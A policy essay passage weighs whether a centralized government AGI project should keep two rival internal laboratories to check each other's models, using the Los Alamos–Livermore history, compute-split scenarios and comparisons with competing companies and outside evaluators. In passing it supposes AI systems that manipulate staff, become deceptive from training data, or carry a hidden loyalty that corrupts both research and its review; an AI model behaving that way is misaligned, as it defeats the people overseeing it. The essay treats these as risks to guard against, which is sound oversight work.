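### Checks without a second developer

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make a single American project safer if the government creates one, but takes no position on whether it should. She would give a civilian board of technical experts final authority over the safety of new models, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding by law.

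A supermajority of the board would have to approve each important step: training a large model, moving to the later stages of training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. Before each step, the staff would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that going ahead is safe. An audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, while a separate team estimated the probability of a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the estimators from the managers because people who have to weigh risks against benefits may distort the estimate.

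Ordinary staff would have ways to object too. Any member of a technical team could stop a training run through a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer stop would need approval from more senior people. Staff could also take a safety concern to an expert panel outside their chain of command. A surrogate would argue the case to keep them anonymous, and they could appeal if they lost.

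These rules would have helped Roy Woodruff, because Livermore's director could not have blocked his only formal route to Washington. But Woodruff already knew what he wanted to say. A dissent panel cannot hear about a mistake until someone notices it, and Hastings-Woodhouse's auditors would not train their own frontier models to compare with the project's.

She does propose a separate team for each line of safety research, so that the project does not depend on one idea. This is closer to the wartime work on two kinds of atomic bomb than to peer review. The teams would pursue different ideas without having to repeat each other's calculations, and they could merge if one idea looked promising.

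Her board members might come from groups such as METR and Redwood Research, since the project may already have recruited most of the companies' staff. They would be independent at first, but their knowledge would become outdated if they spent several years approving models instead of working on them.

### The argument for an internal rival

The history of Los Alamos and Livermore suggests adding a second developer. The argument has three premises:

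1. Secrecy removes outside critics.
2. A rival of equal skill, with access to the work, can replace some of them.
3. One sponsor can maintain two rivals, as the US government has done since 1952.

If all three are true, keeping two laboratories could restore some of the criticism that a secret AGI project had lost. This is an inference from the nuclear record. Neither Hastings-Woodhouse nor Forethought makes the argument, and some writers distrust such comparisons altogether. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Chessen and Martell point out that a warhead has a single purpose, while AGI would have countless uses. This difference is important because a reviewer of an AGI system would have many more ways to miss something.

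Secrecy would remove fewer critics from AI than it did from weapons design, at least initially, because many people outside the project would already know how to train and test large models. The project could also let companies adapt its models and sell access to them, as Forethought suggests for other reasons, and customers would then keep finding faults. But customers cannot test a model that the project keeps for its own use, and outside experts would fall behind once only the project could train the most advanced models. The premise becomes more convincing the longer a project lasts and the less it releases.

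The nuclear record moderately supports the idea that a rival can replace some of these critics. Los Alamos and Livermore corrected each other's plutonium models but shared a mistake about ageing warheads. The evidence from AI is weaker, because neither the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI nor METR's reviews combined a developer's skill with inside access.

A single sponsor did support two rival weapons laboratories, but the arrangement was not secure. Livermore's future was in doubt in 1954 and again in 1995, when the Defense Department, the customer for its weapons, helped save it. An AGI project might have no comparable customer to help protect an internal rival.

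A laboratory founded after a merger might also not be ready in time. Livermore needed two and a half years to achieve its first successful test, and when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, many people in the industry expected AGI before 2030. A sponsor would do better to keep two existing developers intact from the start.

### What the second laboratory would need

The second laboratory needs to be as competent as the first. Its reviewers must be people who could have built the model they are reviewing, and they will keep that skill only by building models of their own. Livermore would have been a poor judge of Los Alamos's designs in 1954, when its own devices were failing. In an AGI project, ambitious researchers would probably want to join whichever team was building the most capable model, so the sponsor would have to divide the experienced staff at the start and give each team work that makes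 people want to stay.

**Different methods.** Two teams that use the same training data and techniques will share many mistakes, and the joint failure formula shows how quickly this reduces the value of a second opinion. The teams should choose their data separately and write their own tests. Funding neglected approaches, as Chessen and Martell propose, could also help. The sponsor should not push too hard for different methods, though, since a team with an unusual but bad method will be a poor reviewer. Some overlap is unavoidable because both teams would learn from much of the same published text.

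Reviewers would need the rival team's model weights, training data and records of failed experiments. Anthropic's exercise with a planted fault suggested how much such access matters. But a laboratory that saw everything from the start might adopt its rival's assumptions. To avoid this, it could use its own models and tests to predict how the new model will behave, and write down those predictions before seeing its rival's results. Both teams could then investigate where the predictions and results disagree.

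In the yearly warhead assessments, a director summarises the rival laboratory's criticism. An AGI project could improve on this by letting each laboratory's director write to Hastings-Woodhouse's board in their own words, with a copy to the congressional committees that oversee the project. Board members could not then say that nobody had told them about an objection.

Livermore was hard to close because it had its own site, its own warheads and political supporters in Washington. A second AI team might have only a share of someone else's data centre, which a manager could quickly reassign. Congress could protect the team by fixing its budget and its share of computing power for several years. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed might do the same if the government signed them with two developers.

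Rival laboratories need a way to settle disputes. Weapons designers used to settle theirs with nuclear tests, and experiments can settle some disputes about AI. If the laboratories disagree about whether certain data made a model deceptive, they can train a copy without those data and compare the two. But no safe experiment can show whether people would keep control of a system much more capable than any before it.

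Someone may therefore have to decide while the laboratories still disagree. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe how difficult this could be for officials. They six times ran an exercise in which an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to make recommendations for the President, which required them to judge whether technical claims about AI were true. A second laboratory could give real officials an expert opinion on such a claim, but the officials would still have to make the decision.

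Hastings-Woodhouse's safety cases put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, which seems right when a mistake could be irreversible. But that burden would also let a jealous laboratory delay its rival by raising endless doubts. One remedy would be to require an objecting laboratory to name the evidence that would change its mind, whenever an experiment could provide it.

### Dividing the computing power

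The second team's computing power will largely determine what it can check. A developer first trains a base model, the large model from which it makes later systems, and then retrains it to follow instructions, reason and behave acceptably. The second team could train its own base model, retrain its rival's base model, or only test the finished system.

Suppose the project has 100 units of computing power a year. Each team spends half of its share on one base model and the rest on retraining, experiments and tests. Retraining the other team's base model takes a tenth as much computing power as making it. Suppose also that the total doubles every year. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare three ways of dividing the total.

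| Split | Base models, in units | Delay to the larger team | Smaller team's lag behind the larger | What the smaller team could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25 and 25 | 1 year | None | Train an equal base model and retrain its rival's several times |
| 80/20 | 40 and 10 | About 4 months | 2 years | Train a smaller base model and retrain its rival's twice |
| 95/5 | 47.5 and 2.5 | About 4 weeks | More than 4 years | Test its rival's model, or retrain it once and do little else |

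The delay is the time the larger team needs to match the 50-unit base model that an undivided project could train immediately. With 80 per cent of the total computing power, it can train a 40-unit model now and a 50-unit model after about four months of growth. The smaller team's base model uses a quarter as much computing power as the larger team's, so it is two doublings, or two years, behind. Both figures cover only computing power, and a team with better methods would lag by less.

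An equal split would produce the best reviewers, but a project that believed it was in a race would be unlikely to accept a year's delay. With 5 per cent, the second team could still do valuable work by examining its rival's weights and running many tests. But its staff would soon lose the skill to train a frontier model, and it would become a well-equipped team of evaluators instead of a rival.

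The 80/20 split looks like the best compromise of the three. The smaller team would keep its own base model, with its own data and methods, so it could notice behaviour that the larger team took for granted. Some faults may appear only in larger models, and the smaller team could look for those by retraining the larger team's model. Retraining would reveal less about faults already in the base model.

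This judgement depends heavily on how much computing power retraining needs. If it needed half as much as making the base model, a single attempt would use the smaller team's entire 20 units. The sponsor would then have to give that team a larger share, or let it use some of the larger team's computers when it reviewed a model.

A permanent 80/20 split would also create a junior laboratory that good researchers might want to leave. The teams could instead swap shares after each generation of models. Both would then have recent experience of the largest training runs, and each would know that the team it was reviewing would soon be reviewing it. That might encourage fair reviews or lead both teams to go easy on each other.

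### Objections to two laboratories

One objection is that a rival team would delay the main one too much. Four months could matter a great deal if China were only three months behind. But the main team would still have far more computing power than any company had before the merger. If three equal companies pooled 100 units, each would have contributed about 33, so a main team with 80 would have more than twice as much as any of them had alone. The objection is stronger for researchers, because experienced ones are scarce and pooling data centres doesn't create more of them.

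Forethought warns that teams within a single project could still race each other. A sponsor that gave more computing power to whichever team made faster progress would recreate the competition it had merged the companies to avoid. It could instead fix each team's share in advance, so that neither could win more by moving faster, and apply the same safety limits to both. Some racing would probably remain, because researchers care about being first even when they gain no money from it.

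**More people would know the secrets.** The project would have two sets of weights to protect, and a thief might need only one. Reviewers from each laboratory would also know a great deal about the other. The project could reduce the risk, though not remove it, by requiring reviewers to work at the site that holds the model and take out only their findings. Forethought observes that some security risks grow with the number of people and buildings, so the added risk depends partly on how many extra staff and sites the second laboratory needs.

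**Both teams would end up using one base model.** A manager looking for savings would question paying for two. Both teams would then inherit the same faults, and one team's AI system might miss a fault in the other's. The nearly identical errors of Meta's two related models show how serious this could be. The sponsor could require two base models by law or contract. If it won't pay for a second one, it should expect the second team to catch mainly mistakes from the later stages of training.

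**AI systems would do the research for both laboratories.** If both used the same AI system to write code and analyse experiments, an error or hidden loyalty in that system could affect both the work and its review. Each laboratory could check the other using only its own systems, but the smaller laboratory's systems would probably be weaker and slower, and the larger one would have to wait for its reviews.

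Waiting would become harder as research accelerated. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a case in which AI makes development 30 times faster, which could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. At that speed, a yearly review would cover 30 years' work at the old pace. The laboratories would need to review each other at every new stage of a model, and the board would need to limit research to a pace both could follow, a limit that would be very hard to keep during a race.

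**Leaders could silence the rival.** Forethought thinks a very powerful project's internal checks and balances would be less robust than competition between companies, because a leader can repeal a rule. A second laboratory is vulnerable in the same way if its budget, computers and security clearances all come from the people it criticises. Nuclear history is less reassuring here, because Los Alamos and Livermore shared a sponsor and so had the same weakness.

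Several governments would be harder to control than one. Forethought's international plan would put half of the computing power outside the United States, so one of the two laboratories could be there too. If the treaty treated closing a laboratory as a major decision, the United States could not do it with only 52 per cent of the votes. The plan contains neither provision, and a government powerful enough to ignore the treaty might ignore them too. An internal rival would protect better against mistaken leaders than against leaders who want to seize power.

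### Companies and outside evaluators

A government has at least two alternatives to a project with internal rivals. It could let several companies compete, or create a single development team and invite outside evaluators to examine its work.

| What the critic needs | Two laboratories in one project | Several companies | One team with outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Equal, if both train large models | Equal among the leading companies | Good at testing, with little or no experience of building frontier models |
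| Different methods | Only if the sponsor pays for them | Some, though models still share errors | Separate tests, but no separate frontier model |
| Access | The sponsor can order it | Trade secrets limit it | Depends on the agreement |
| A way to be heard | A direct line to the board | Publication and contact with regulators | Publication, if the agreement allows it |
| Security | Depends on the sponsor | Own investors and customers | Own organisation, but the project can end access |
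| Evidence to settle disputes | Joint experiments | Public use and published tests | The evaluators' tests |

The companies are best placed to disagree with a government or with each other, because no single leader pays all their staff. But they have little access to each other's models, because each has commercial reasons to keep its own closed to rivals. A government could partly correct this by requiring companies to let qualified staff from competitors examine their models at a secure site. Companies would object that rivals might copy their work, and the government would have to limit what reviewers could take away. If the rule worked, the country could get much of the benefit of two internal laboratories without merging the companies.

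Outside evaluators are the cheapest of the three, and developers have already begun to use them. By December 2026 OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Zvi. In a single project, evaluators would lose the chance to compare several developers, as METR has done. They would have only one set of frontier models and safeguards to study, and perhaps no public use to reveal what they had missed.

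A project with two laboratories could still employ outside evaluators, who would be most useful for finding assumptions that both laboratories shared. The second laboratory would be more useful for answering questions that require another frontier model.

Allied countries might also provide a rival that American leaders could not close. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that these allies may need their own frontier AI after the US government used export controls to shut down the model Fable 5. But he says they have failed for years to get close to the frontier. Even if they succeeded, Washington would be unlikely to give a foreign laboratory full access to its models.

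If the only aim is to catch errors, several companies with compulsory access to each other's models look better than a single project with two laboratories. They would offer much the same expertise, and the government could not silence them all by cutting one budget. A government might still centralise for other reasons, such as preventing theft or gaining time to pause. In that case it should keep two of the existing developers separate, with their own staff and base models, because recreating a rival after a merger would be much harder.
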